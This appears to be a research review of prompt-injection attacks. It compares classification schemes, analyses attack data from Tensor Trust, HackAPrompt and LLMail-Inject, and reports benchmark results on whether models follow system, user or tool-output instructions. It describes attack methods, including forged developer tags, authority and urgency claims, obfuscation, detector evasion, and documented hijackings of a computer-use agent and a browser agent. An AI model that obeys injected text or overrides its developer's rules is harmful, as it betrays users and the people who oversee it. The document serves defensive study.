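| A role given to the model | Scenario framing | A role the writer claims to have | Social engineering |
| A label marking the instruction as important | Instruction manipulation | A real-world deadline | Social engineering |
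| A ban on refusing | Output coercion | An argument against refusing | Social engineering |
| An invented earlier reply by the assistant | Structural spoofing | An order about how the next reply should begin | Output coercion |
| A request to translate some text | Instruction manipulation | A request written in another language | Obfuscation |
| A purpose in the real world | Social engineering | A purpose inside a fictional world | Scenario framing |
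| Invisible characters that reach the model | Obfuscation | Ordinary text that only the page layout hides | None; this is delivery |

Suppose the neighbour asks for the poem in her email, says she runs the translation service, and adds that she needs the poem before the party starts at three. Her email uses three techniques from two classes. The plain command is instruction manipulation, while the authority claim and the urgency are both social engineering. The email is not obfuscation, because nothing in it is in code or another language. It also doesn't imitate a tag or message format, constrain the reply beyond asking for a poem, or propose a role or imaginary world for the model.

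Small changes to the request can affect how it is classified. If the neighbour called it important but gave no deadline, it would count as emphasis, a type of instruction manipulation, instead of urgency. If she wrote it in Welsh, it would also count as obfuscation. If she wrote it in white type on a white background, its classification would stay the same, because the model would receive the same words.

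### Fake tags and claims in prose

The neighbour's claim to run the service and a forged developer tag would assert the same authority, but Damianakis and Psounis put them in different classes because they see them as targeting different decisions by the model. A forged tag is meant to make the model misidentify where the text came from. If it succeeds, the model gives the email the rank of a developer message. A claim in prose isn't meant to change how the model identifies the source. The model can still treat the text as an email, which has no authority, and comply because the email gives what looks like a good reason.

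The two failures call for different remedies. Developers can counter forged tags by marking off outside text so that nothing inside it can pass for a tag. This would not help against the prose claim, which needs no special characters. For the prose claim, Damianakis and Psounis recommend checking the writer's authority outside the prompt or training the model to resist persuasion. The division also matches Ye and colleagues' distinction between misidentifying a source and failing to follow the ranking.

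All of this assumes that models identify sources by format and treat prose only as argument. But a model might take a sentence such as the neighbour's as evidence of where the text came from. The sentence would then change the apparent source, just as the tag does, and the tactics on either side of the boundary would differ in wording but cause the same kind of failure. Damianakis and Psounis allow for this in their rules for revising the scheme, but they did not run the experiment that would settle it.

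### When the number of classes could change

Damianakis and Psounis would add a seventh class only if a candidate met four conditions. It must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers. It must not be expressible as a technique of an existing class without changing that mechanism. It must recur in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents. And it must be the target of a kind of defence that differs from the defences against the other classes.

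They would merge two classes if models turned out to process both parts of the text in one decision, or if every technique in one class could be recast as a technique in the other without changing how it works.

Under these rules, several supposedly new tactics are old constructions. When an attacker escalates over many messages, each message counts as commitment, and spreading them over several turns counts as delivery. Text inside an image is ordinary text delivered differently. A string produced by an optimising program is classified by its surface form, usually under non-semantic sequences.

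The requirement for a distinct defence is odd in a scheme based on how models process text. A mechanism can exist before anyone knows how to counter it, but under this rule it could not become a class until someone found a distinct defence. The requirement makes more sense if the classes are meant to organise defenders' work.

### Tests of the scheme

Damianakis and Psounis tried to place all 1,488 categories from the 44 earlier schemes into the six classes, and found that none required a seventh. They assigned 779 to at least one class and judged that the other 709 described something else, such as a goal or a delivery route.

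This is decent evidence that the scheme is broad, but the test was not hard to pass. The two researchers placed the categories themselves and could set aside any that did not concern construction, as they did with nearly half. Instruction manipulation also includes any command that fits nowhere else. Some placements look strained. They call their placement of Tensor Trust's "access code placeholder", in which a player enters a description of the code, only the "closest match". They file HackAPrompt's context overflow under obfuscation, as a form of padding, which describes how the text looks. The attack worked by limiting the length of the reply, not by making anything harder to read.

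A separate question is whether different readers would apply the labels in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 injected texts and quoted the words that justified each label. Damianakis then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers or where the texts came from. The two researchers measured agreement with a score called micro-F1, which pools the labels from all the texts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

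$TP$ is the number of labels that both the model and Damianakis gave, $FP$ the number that only the model gave, and $FN$ the number that only Damianakis gave. The score was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 means complete agreement.

The labels are less dependable for any single text than they look when pooled. Damianakis and the model chose the same set of classes for 87% of the texts, but the same set of techniques for only 56%. The model also applied the obfuscation label somewhat too often, since Damianakis agreed with only 89% of its labels for that class. But neither ever labeled a text as forged tags when the other labeled it as a prose claim. Readers can evidently tell these two constructions apart, whether or not the models under attack treat them differently.

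The larger weakness is that the only human judge helped invent the scheme. His agreement with Claude shows that a model can follow the written rules as their author understands them, but someone who had no part in writing them might read them differently. HackAPrompt's 75% is not directly comparable, because it comes from a different measure and a much older model.

Damianakis and Psounis also asked whether the classes would emerge if nobody supplied them. They took 4,663 templates, which are attack texts with the specific request removed, and ran them through an encoder, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They instructed it to represent each text's rhetorical strategy and not its topic. A clustering program then divided the templates into 33 groups without seeing any labels. To compare these groups with the PIAtlas labels, the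 researchers used adjusted mutual information:

$$\mathrm{AMI}(U,V)=\frac{I(U;V)-\mathbb{E}[I(U;V)]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(U)+H(V)\big)-\mathbb{E}[I(U;V)]}$$

$U$ is the set of clusters and $V$ the set of labels. $I(U;V)$ measures how much knowing a template's cluster reduces uncertainty about its labels, $\mathbb{E}[I(U;V)]$ is its expected value for random groups of the same sizes, and $H$ measures how varied each grouping is. A score of 0 means the two groupings match only as well as expected by chance, and 1 means they are identical.

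The clusters scored 0.51, well above chance and above the 0.36 that the same encoder reached without the instruction about strategy. But simply grouping the templates by the benchmark (the published test set) they came from scored 0.40. One benchmark supplied 2,000 of the templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names. Without that benchmark, the clusters scored 0.37 and grouping by benchmark scored 0.32.

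Much of the agreement seems to come from the style of each benchmark. Two templates that used the same techniques shared a cluster 48% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.2% of the time if they came from different ones, which is less often than two templates picked at random. If the clusters reflected how the templates were constructed, the source benchmark should have mattered far less. Damianakis and Psounis attribute this to the encoder, which still responds to topic and vocabulary. They may be right, but the result gives little independent support for these particular divisions.

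### Are the six decisions real?

None of these tests examined a model as it decided whether to obey. Other researchers devised the categories, a person and a model labeled the attacks by reading their texts, and the clusters came from an encoder that was never a target. Nobody has shown that any language model makes six separate decisions about an instruction. A model might judge source and reason together, or do nothing that resembles weighing reasons.

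Damianakis and Psounis largely concede this. They present the six decisions as a simplified account of how models behave, not of how they are built, and call the number six a heuristic that further evidence could overturn. They defend the number on practical grounds. The six parts seem to cover everything an attacker can change once the request and the delivery are fixed. No class is redundant, since each part can change while the other five stay the same. Six is also a convenient level of detail, since merging social engineering with scenario framing would lose the difference between giving a reason and changing the situation.

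The reply is a good defence of PIAtlas as a vocabulary, because it shows that a writer can vary six features of a text independently. But a model may not respond to those features independently, just as a reader's reaction to a letter's tone may depend on its letterhead. The merge rule reflects this, since it depends on how models read the parts, which we can learn only by experimenting on models.

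### Sorting by context instead

In *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026), Chang, Nikolić and colleagues propose a rival scheme that treats the whole system as a black box and makes no assumptions about how a model decides. They classify an injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that reads it, arguing that the words alone cannot show whether something is an attack. For example, if a document contains an order to send a finished report to some address, an assistant should obey if its task is to carry out the document's instructions, but not if its task is to summarise the document.

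Their scheme consists of nine questions, each with two possible answers:

- Does the system trust the source?
- Is the attack in one piece or spread over several?
- Can the user see it?
- Could a person understand it without decoding it?
- Does it depend on a condition?
- Does it try to change what the agent remembers or how it is set up?
- Is it on the same topic as the user's task?
- Does it change which actions the agent takes, or only their content?
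- Does it leave the user's task intact?

The answers give $2^9 = 512$ possible combinations. Chang and colleagues included a question only if no other question covered it and if the answer affected which defences could work. Some of the questions are hard to answer consistently. For example, the team had to rule that booking a flight and booking a hotel are different topics. The scheme covers only indirect injection, so it cannot classify the attacks in HackAPrompt or Tensor Trust, where the attacker was the user.

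Both schemes have been applied to the same incident. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a PDF could hijack Claude while it was operating a computer. The file contained an encoded harmful command, a false claim that the machine was a sandbox for security tests, and a direct order to run the command. Damianakis and Psounis label these obfuscation, scenario framing and instruction manipulation. Chang and colleagues record that the attack was visible but needed decoding, was on topic because the user had asked Claude to follow the file's setup steps, and added an action while leaving the user's task intact. The two descriptions share only the encoding. PIAtlas has no label for how well the order fitted the user's task, and the nine questions do not cover the false claim about the sandbox.

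The schemes also disagree about invisible characters. PIAtlas classes them as obfuscation, together with codes and foreign languages. Chang and colleagues classified one instruction carried by such characters as hidden from the user but directly readable, because a person could understand the text once it was made visible.

Their scheme also leaves out claims of authority. Chang and colleagues told the language models that did the labelling to separate an attack's goal from any deception or claim of authority that supported it. Two emails asking for the same poem could receive the same nine answers even if one carried a forged developer tag and the other said in prose that it came from the developer.

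## Does the frequency of a tactic show how well it works?

Only loosely. In the list that Toyer and colleagues made of successful Tensor Trust attacks, "ask directly" appears 374 times and role-play 22 times. Asking directly may have worked better, or players may simply have tried it more often. If players use tactic $t$ in $A_t$ attacks and a share $p_t$ of those attacks succeed, the number of successes is

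$$S_t = A_t \, p_t$$

The list gives only $S_t$.

The game's full log shows that $S_t$ can be misleading on its own. Chen and colleagues sorted 300,092 attacks, excluding very short texts and stolen access codes, by how the player got the text. In about three quarters of the attacks, the player was the first person to use the text. Only 4.1% of those attacks succeeded, but they produced about 9,000 break-ins. When players used a text that someone had earlier sent against them, 16.4% of attacks succeeded, but there were far fewer attempts and only about 4,400 break-ins. Original texts therefore produced about twice as many break-ins, even though each attempt was only a quarter as likely to succeed.

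Even $p_t$ depends on where the attacker places the injection as well as on the tactic. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Direct injections succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. A tactic that entrants mostly placed in documents would look stronger than one they mostly typed directly to the model, even if the wording made no difference.

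The success rate also depends on who was attacking and what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 464 entrants and 13 models, in which a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Entrants made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing the replies, submitted 67,634 of those attempts for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted.

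### How players copied attacks

Toyer and colleagues tracked the eight largest topics over nine weeks of Tensor Trust and saw tactics rise and fall in popularity. At first most players asked directly for what they wanted. Later they took up the "sentient door" role-play, and by the end they were using the odd token "artisanlib". The game's design encouraged these shifts, because players could read every attack on their own account and the model's reply. A tactic's total therefore depends partly on which weeks the researchers sampled.

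Chen and colleagues measured the copying directly, using all 563,349 attack records. They compared different texts for the same player at the same moment. Comparing players who had received an attack with players who had not would have been misleading, because active players both receive and make more attacks. Each case began when a player first received a particular text from someone else. The researchers then sampled up to five other texts that had circulated in the previous 24 hours among accounts with similar balances and the same model. They excluded any that the player had used before or received in the following two weeks.

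Within a week, players had used 10.0% of the texts that had beaten them against somebody else. They had used only 0.03% of the matched texts. To check that the gap did not come from some texts being better known than others, the researchers fitted this model:

$$Y_{ejt} = \beta\,\mathrm{Received}_{ej} + \gamma \log(1+\mathrm{Popularity}_{jt}) + \alpha_e + \delta_j + \varepsilon_{ejt}$$

$Y_{ejt}$ is 1 if the player in case $e$ used text $j$ within seven days and 0 otherwise. $\alpha_e$ accounts for everything about the player and the moment, $\delta_j$ accounts for everything about the text, and $\beta$ is the remaining difference in the probability of use between players who had received the text and those who had not. For texts that had beaten the player, $\beta$ was between 8.8 and 10.0 percentage points, depending on which controls the researchers included.

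Copying from the attack history is the most natural explanation. If players had instead picked up the texts by talking to their attackers outside the game, they should also have used some of the same attackers' other texts, but they used those no more often than any other matched text. An attacker could still have shared one particular text, and nobody assigned attacks to players at random.

The near-misses show that players copied attacks because the game scored them as successes. Near-misses are attacks that the game scored as failures because the model kept writing after "access granted". Players reused only 1.0% of them, against 0.7% of ordinary failures, and the difference disappeared once the researchers held the text, the defence and the attacker fixed. In 58% of near-misses, the same attacker broke in within the hour, usually with a different text. Players then reused the successful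 text in 18% of these cases and the near-miss in 1.4%.

This made sense for the game, but it is a problem for anyone using the log to study authority. A near-miss often did override the defender's instructions and failed only because the model output extra text. Texts that got the model to stop after two words spread, while others that overrode the defender's instructions just as well did not.

Removing duplicates only partly corrects for copying, because players edited what they copied. Chen and colleagues sorted 271,378 distinct texts into families of near-copies, the largest with 1,667 texts. A coder compared 130 pairs of texts, each pair from the same family, and judged every pair to be edited versions of one text. Toyer and colleagues counted distinct attacks, so their totals could still include many edits of the same original.

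The 16.4% success rate for received texts suggests that players copy what works, which would make popularity some guide to effectiveness. But players judged a text by what it had done to their own account. Among players who received the same text, those it had beaten were about 10 percentage points more likely to reuse it than those it had not. So an attack that happened to meet weak defences early could spread further than an equally good one that did not. Players also often changed their defences after a break-in, so a popular attack increasingly met defences written with it in mind.

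### Curated benchmarks and a live competition

The counts in a benchmark depend on its makers' choices, not on players' choices. Damianakis and Psounis used their six PIAtlas classes to label 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, 4,000 templates from the LLMail-Inject competition, and thirteen publicly disclosed incidents. Entrants in LLMail-Inject knew which defences they faced. A text can belong to several classes, so the columns add up to more than the total.

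| Class | Benchmark templates | LLMail-Inject templates | Incidents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 13 |
| Structural spoofing (imitating a trusted source's format) | 35% | 76% | 5 |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% | 1 |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% | 2 |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% | 2 |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% | 2 |

Obfuscation is rare in some collections but appears in most attacks in others. Nearly every attack includes instruction manipulation because even a bare command counts, so the tactic's frequency cannot distinguish attacks that work from attacks that fail.

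Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence favour the classes that benchmarks neglect. The difference remains after the figures are corrected against a sample that Damianakis labelled by hand. Obfuscation in the competition falls from 69% to 63% and social engineering from 67% to 59%, both still far above the benchmark figures.

However, the benchmark figures depend heavily on one source, which makes them less reliable. Agent Security Bench supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 templates, and almost none of these use social engineering or obfuscation. Without them, social engineering appears in about 52% of the benchmark templates instead of 29%, and its gap with the competition shrinks by well over half. Obfuscation rises only to about 9%, so that gap remains, as does the one for structural spoofing.

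### How LLMail-Inject worked

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to attack a simulated email assistant that could read a user's messages and send new ones. An entrant wrote one email, which the organisers put in the user's mailbox. The user then made a fixed request, such as asking for a summary of recent messages. The entrant won if the email reached the model, escaped detection and made the assistant send a message with specified contents to a specified address.

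There were four kinds of mailbox task. In the first, the assistant read two emails, and in the second it read ten. In the third, a search program chose which emails to show the model, so the entrant's email might not appear. In the fourth, the entrant also had to steal a figure from another email. The organisers combined these tasks with two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and with several defences. One marked outside text so that the model could recognise it. Three others tried to detect injections, using a text classifier, a language model as judge, and the internal activations of a Phi model, which processed the emails even when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. The hardest levels used all the defences together.

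Entrants knew which defence each level used and could read public descriptions of how it worked. They did not know the system prompt, the exact markers or the name of the email tool. They could not read the model's reply, but they learned which steps their email had completed. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. The second ran for five weeks from March 2025 and drew 90,916. The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase and added a blocklist that rejected first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them. They caution against attributing the lower success rate to any single change because they changed so much at once.

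### Why the competition's attacks look different

Two possible reasons for the difference are that entrants faced a known defence and that they all had the same email task. Every attack had to be an email meant to make the assistant send a message. Real business email is full of requests with reasons and deadlines, so a persuasive note from a supposed colleague is an obvious attack to write, with or without a defence.

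Repetition could also have inflated the shares. Damianakis and Psounis kept LLMail-Inject apart from the benchmarks because its near-duplicates would otherwise have dominated the count. Teams typically worked on one level until something succeeded and then tried the same approach on others. Still, the collection has some variety. When Abdelnabi and colleagues clustered the prompts, 92,615 did not resemble any group closely enough to join a cluster. The blocklist would have helped limit repetition, but Damianakis and Psounis drew their sample entirely from the first phase, before it existed.

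Most of the attacks also failed. Of the 148,514 distinct LLMail-Inject submissions in Damianakis and Psounis's collection, 1.4% achieved their goal, or 2.2% including those from an earlier competition. Their sample overrepresents texts that made the assistant use its email tool, but the percentages still mainly describe what people tried. If 69% of a mostly unsuccessful set used obfuscation, it could be because obfuscation helped or because many people wrongly expected it to.

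Entrants also had to both evade the detectors and influence the model, and a tactic could help with one while hurting the other. In the first phase, the model used the email tool in response to 19% of the submissions that detectors had flagged (about 34,000 of 183,000), but only 4% of those that reached it unflagged (about 7,200 of 180,000). Some of the unflagged emails were harmless tests, which exaggerates the difference. Still, Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between escaping detection and influencing the model. Because obfuscation makes text harder to inspect, its popularity may reflect what entrants thought of the detectors and have little bearing on how the model ranked an email against the user's request.

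Comparing defended and undefended levels with the same task and the same entrants would help to separate these explanations. Damianakis and Psounis pooled all the levels in the first phase, so their figures do not allow this comparison.

Abdelnabi and colleagues avoided a similar trap when they compared the difficulty of levels. The raw success rate mixed difficulty with the effort teams put in, so they used a team success rate:

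$$\mathrm{TSR} = \frac{\text{teams that solved the level}}{\text{teams that attempted it}}$$

Each team counts once per level, however many emails it sent, so a persistent team can't dominate the result. Teams still chose which levels to attempt, though. The result also describes levels rather than tactics, and a team might try several tactics before one email succeeds.

### Combined tactics, missing tactics and real incidents

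Attacks usually combine tactics. The median benchmark template in PIAtlas uses two classes and three techniques. Only 38% of the templates use a single class, 77% use one or two, and none uses more than five. Obfuscation appears in 252 templates but is used alone in only four, and output coercion appears in 391 but is used alone in only three. LLMail-Inject attacks tend to combine more classes, with about three quarters using at least three.

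If an email that imitates a system notice and claims urgency succeeds, it counts as a success for both structural spoofing and social engineering. But the urgency may have had no effect, or even made the email less likely to succeed.

Counts are more useful for finding what a benchmark leaves out. Researchers often test agents with AgentDojo, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDyn, but each of these benchmarks covers only two to four of the six classes (a class counts as covered if it appears in at least 5% of templates). None of the four contains any scenario framing, so even resisting every attack in AgentDojo doesn't show whether a model resists scenario framing. The only two benchmarks that cover all six classes with genuine injections are small, with 154 and 20 templates.

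Results on the competition's attacks suggest that such omissions matter. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from LLMail-Inject against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. These attacks succeeded 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% for attacks in earlier benchmarks. The mix of tactics may not fully explain the difference, because people had also written and revised the competition attacks against live defences, while the benchmarks used fixed templates.

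The attacks in the thirteen incidents look simpler than those in the competition. None needed more than three classes of tactic, and some needed only one. In 2025, for example, researchers at the browser company Brave showed that a plain command in a Reddit comment could take over Perplexity's Comet browser. A spoiler tag hid the command from the user. Damianakis and Psounis found that in many of the incidents, as in this one, the ingenuity was in the delivery.

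This set doesn't show that elaborate wording is unnecessary, because it is small, leans towards systems connected to tools, and contains only successful attacks. Someone who demonstrates a flaw can stop at the first text that works, so a simple text may have worked because the application was weak. Competition entrants had to keep trying against defences that many of these products may not have had.

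### What counts can support

The frequency of a tactic is good evidence of what attackers believe will work, especially when they get little feedback. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screning* (2026) examined injections that job applicants had put in real résumés. About 60% combined several tactics and about 28% were plain commands. None contained the unreadable strings that optimising programs produce, which researchers have studied extensively. Applicants rarely find out whether a hidden instruction affected the decision, so these figures reflect what they expect to work more than what they have seen work. The figures are still useful for building detectors, because they show what people actually send.

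They cannot show how much weight a model gives to a source. Suppose researchers want to know whether the neighbour's claim to run the translation service makes the assistant more likely to write her poem. Counting successful emails that contain such claims would not help, because those emails also differ in their requests, their other tactics and the systems that read them. The researchers need to send the same request $r$ to the same model many times, with and without the claim $c$, and measure

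$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{poem} \mid r + c) - \Pr(\text{poem} \mid r)$$

Researchers must keep the system prompt and the position of the email the same, and count failures as well as successes. Adding a sentence also makes the email longer, so a third version should contain an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Even then, a positive $\Delta$ would show only that the claim mattered. To find out whether the model gives more weight to the developer than to the user, researchers have to test conflicting instructions from the two and swap which of them gives which instruction.

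## When system and user instructions conflict, which does the model follow?

Models released in 2024 usually followed the user on simple matters such as length or language. The strongest models tested in 2026 follow the system instruction in well over 90% of conflicts. Weaker ones still often follow the user instead, and most are easier to redirect with text in an email or web page than with a direct request from the user.

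### The conflict trial

A well-designed conflict trial uses two instructions that a model can easily follow separately. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the system message requires at least ten sentences and the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. A program counts the sentences and records which instruction the response followed. In a second trial, the researchers swap the limits, so the system message asks for the short post.

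Geng and colleagues used six pairs of conflicting instructions. The other five set English against French, capitals against lowercase, at least 300 words against fewer than 50, including two keywords against avoiding them, and using the word "like" at least five times against using it less than twice. Applying each pair to 100 writing tasks in both directions gave $100 \times 6 \times 2 = 1{,}200$ test items. They also made a longer, more realistic version of each item.

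Each response satisfies only the system's constraint, only the user's, or neither, and $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ are the respective shares of responses with these outcomes. A post written partly in English and partly in French satisfies neither constraint, because each constraint allows only one language.

The researchers also tested the models on each constraint alone, because a model that cannot write to an exact length would fail the trial regardless of who set the limit. In the table below, the first column gives the range across the short and long versions of the items, and the second gives the average over both versions and three message arrangements.

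| Model | Followed a single constraint | Followed the system's constraint under conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83–86% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75–80% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84–90% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80–84% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 86–91% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 46% |

The models could mostly do what the system message asked, and stopped doing it when the user asked for the opposite.

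### When habit looks like obedience

Suppose a model writes long posts regardless of its instructions. If the system message calls for ten sentences and the user message for fewer than five, the model scores 100% for obeying the system message. If the limits are swapped, it scores zero. Its average is 50%, which is higher than any model's in the table, even though it ignores both instructions.

Testing both directions therefore stops a habit from raising the average above one half, and it makes low scores easier to interpret. Qwen's 10% is too far below one half to come from habit alone, so the model must have favoured the user's instruction or satisfied neither. The scores of OpenAI's two models are more ambiguous, because a model that ignored roles but satisfied one of the two constraints in 90% of trials would score 45%.

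To separate choosing the wrong side from satisfying neither, Geng and colleagues defined a priority adherence ratio, which counts only the responses that satisfied exactly one constraint:

$$\mathrm{PAR} = \frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2}$$

Under the simplest arrangement, GPT-4o remarked in 12% of its responses that its instructions contradicted each other. Of those responses, 47.9% satisfied the system's constraint, 0.7% satisfied the user's and 51.4% satisfied neither. The ratio leaves out the last group, so it is $0.479/(0.479+0.007) \approx 0.99$ even though more than half of the responses failed. Geng and colleagues think this pattern probably comes from OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. The Llama models remarked on the conflict more often, and when they did, they followed the user more often than the system.

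A second measure, constraint bias, describes the habits themselves. The researchers put both constraints in the user message, said nothing about priority, and averaged over the two orders. If a model follows constraint $c_1$ at rate $R_{c1}$ and its opposite at rate $R_{c2}$, then

$$\mathrm{CB} = \frac{R_{c1}-R_{c2}}{R_{c1}+R_{c2}}$$

A value of 0 means no preference, and 0.5 means the model follows $c_1$ three times as often as $c_2$. Many of the biases were larger than 0.5. All six models favoured lowercase over capitals, more than ten sentences over fewer than five, and leaving the keywords out over including them. They differed on word count, where Qwen strongly favoured the short answer and Llama-3.1-8B the long one. An experimenter who put only the lowercase instruction in the system message, and never the capitals one, would have greatly overestimated how reliably these models follow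 system messages.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from the same period on a wider range of tasks, with 3,538 examples. It presented each task in three forms: all the instructions in one user message, compatible instructions spread over several roles, and conflicting instructions. GPT-4o scored 92%, 91% and 70%, respectively. Llama-3.1-70B scored 92%, 79% and 14%, so it lost 13 points because the instructions came in separate messages, even without a conflict. Qwen-2-72B, the best open model, scored 48% under conflict.

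In some IHEval failures, the model combined the conflicting instructions. When the system message asked for the verbs in a passage and the user asked for a Spanish translation, Claude 3 Sonnet listed the verbs in Spanish.

### Subtracting what the model would do anyway

In a typical conflict trial, the system and user instructions have different roles, but the system instruction also comes first and is separate from the task. A model that tends to follow the last instruction it reads will therefore follow the user's instruction even if it ignores role tags.

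In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of opposing instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format that programs can read) or plain English, using the past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They tested each pair in both directions, swapping which instruction came from the system and which from the user. With fifty tasks and various wordings, this made 114,800 prompts per model. When given only one instruction, eight models followed it at least 94% of the time, whether it came from the system or the user. When the two conflicted, the rate at which these models followed the system instruction ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%.

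After reading samples of the responses, the team revised the programs that checked them for 19 of the 41 pairs. A simple word search, for instance, would penalise a response that contains a forbidden word only in a promise to avoid it.

In the control, the researchers put both instructions into the user message, one after the other, and recorded how often the model followed the first, a rate they call $D_{\text{first}}$. They subtracted this from the system compliance rate for plainly worded conflicts to get the System Authority Delta:

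$$\mathrm{SAD} = \mathrm{SCR}_{\text{plain}} - D_{\text{first}}$$

In a made-up example, model A follows the system instruction in 60% of conflict trials, but when both instructions come from the user, it follows the first in 70% of trials. Its delta is $0.60-0.70=-0.10$. Model B follows the system instruction in 40% of conflict trials and the first of two user instructions in 15%, so its delta is $0.40-0.15=+0.25$. Model A follows the system instruction more often, but only model B gives an instruction more weight because it is in the system message.

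The eight real models fell into three groups:

| Group | Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| Hierarchy | gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Hierarchy | Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| No effect | Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| No effect | Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Anti-hierarchy | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Anti-hierarchy | Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Anti-hierarchy | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

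Gemma 3 27B happens to provide a check on the measure. Google gave this model no separate system role, so the software pastes the system text into the user's message. Its delta should therefore be about zero, and it is. The model commented on the contradiction in 34% of its responses, but chose between the two sides almost at random.

A negative delta means that moving an instruction from the user message to the system message made the model less likely to follow it. So the Llama models do respond to the difference between the two messages, but in the opposite direction from what developers want. One possible reason is that the system instruction is further from the task. Another is that these models learned to treat system messages as general settings and the user's message as the specific request that adjusts them. The delta doesn't show which explanation is right, because moving an instruction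 to the system message changes its tag and also splits the text into two messages. To separate the explanations, researchers have to vary position and label independently. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) notes that most benchmarks set each conflict between just two levels.

In the Gemma 4 family, the delta rises with size, from −0.03 for the smallest model tested to +0.19 and then +0.45 for the largest. Size alone can't explain this, because the two Llama models also differ greatly in size but have almost the same negative delta. Geng and colleagues also found GPT-4o slightly less obedient than GPT-4o mini. Balp-Straffon and colleagues suspect that Google trained the largest Gemma 4 model more thoroughly on the hierarchy.

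### Stronger models in 2026

All the models in that experiment have downloadable weights, and most are small. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including leading commercial models of early 2026 and some models at more than one reasoning setting. It ran each of 2,323 conflict scenarios and 365 controls without a conflict five times. In 499 of the conflicts, the user contradicts the system message. In the other 1,824, a tool returns text, such as an email, file or web page, containing an instruction that conflicts with the user's task or the system's rules.

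Besides format, the system's rules limit the topics the model may discuss, the data it may disclose, the tools it may call and the values it may give those tools. They also forbid it to misreport what a tool returned. Code checks most of the scenarios, and a language model judges the rest. On a set of 300 responses, all of the judge's pass or fail decisions matched human labels.

The table shows the percentage of conflicts in which a model followed the higher-ranked instruction, with separate columns for rules about format and rules about disclosing data. "Reasoning" marks models that write out their reasoning before answering.

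| Model | System over user: all | Format | Disclosure | Over tool output: all | Format | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98 | 98 | 96 | 97 | 88 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 96 | 99 | 99 | 93 | 87 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93 | 92 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 93 | 98 | 69 | 61 | 53 | 47 |
| GLM 5 | 86 | 82 | 91 | 72 | 38 | 91 |
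| GPT-4o | 86 | 80 | 96 | 62 | 31 | 100 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60 | 62 | 56 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean of all 32 | 85 | 85 | 82 | 70 | 50 | 80 |

GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning had the best overall score, 97.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 97.2%. Models passed the controls 97% to 98% of the time on average, so the low scores in the table are mostly due to the conflicts.

The rise from Control Illusion's 10–46% to these figures reflects differences between the tests as well as any progress in the models. GPT-4o, which is in both tests, followed the system's constraint in 41% of Control Illusion's trials but scores 86% on IH-Benchmark's conflicts between system and user, and 80% on the ones about format. IH-Benchmark often counts a refusal as a pass, because a model that declines to answer has not broken a prohibition, whereas a refusal in Control Illusion would usually satisfy neither constraint.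 IH-Benchmark's system messages also describe an assistant with a job, while the system message in Control Illusion's simplest trials contained only the constraint.

The comparison is fairer within IH-Benchmark, where GPT-5.4 scores far higher than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o, a 2024 model, still beat 13 of the other 31 configurations overall, and all 13 are newer. Following the hierarchy doesn't seem to improve automatically as models get better at other things.

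A user can also cause a conflict without meaning to. If the system message forbids the word "example", one user might demand that the model say it, and another might ask what "e.g." stands for. Models followed the rule slightly less often with indirect requests like the second (83%) than with open challenges (86%). The reasoning version of Grok 4.20 dropped from 96% on open challenges to 86% on indirect requests. Indirect requests are harder because the model has to notice that an ordinary answer would break the rule.

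Models followed a ban on using any tools 53% of the time, the lowest rate for any rule tested, compared with 90% for a ban on one named tool.

### Instructions inside tool output

Of the 32 configurations, 27 were better at resisting conflicting requests from users than those in tool output. The two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.83, but they differ widely for some models. The reasoning version of Grok 4.20 resisted 93% of conflicting requests from users and only 61% of those in tool output. Claude Opus 4.6 did better on requests in tool output, where it made no errors.

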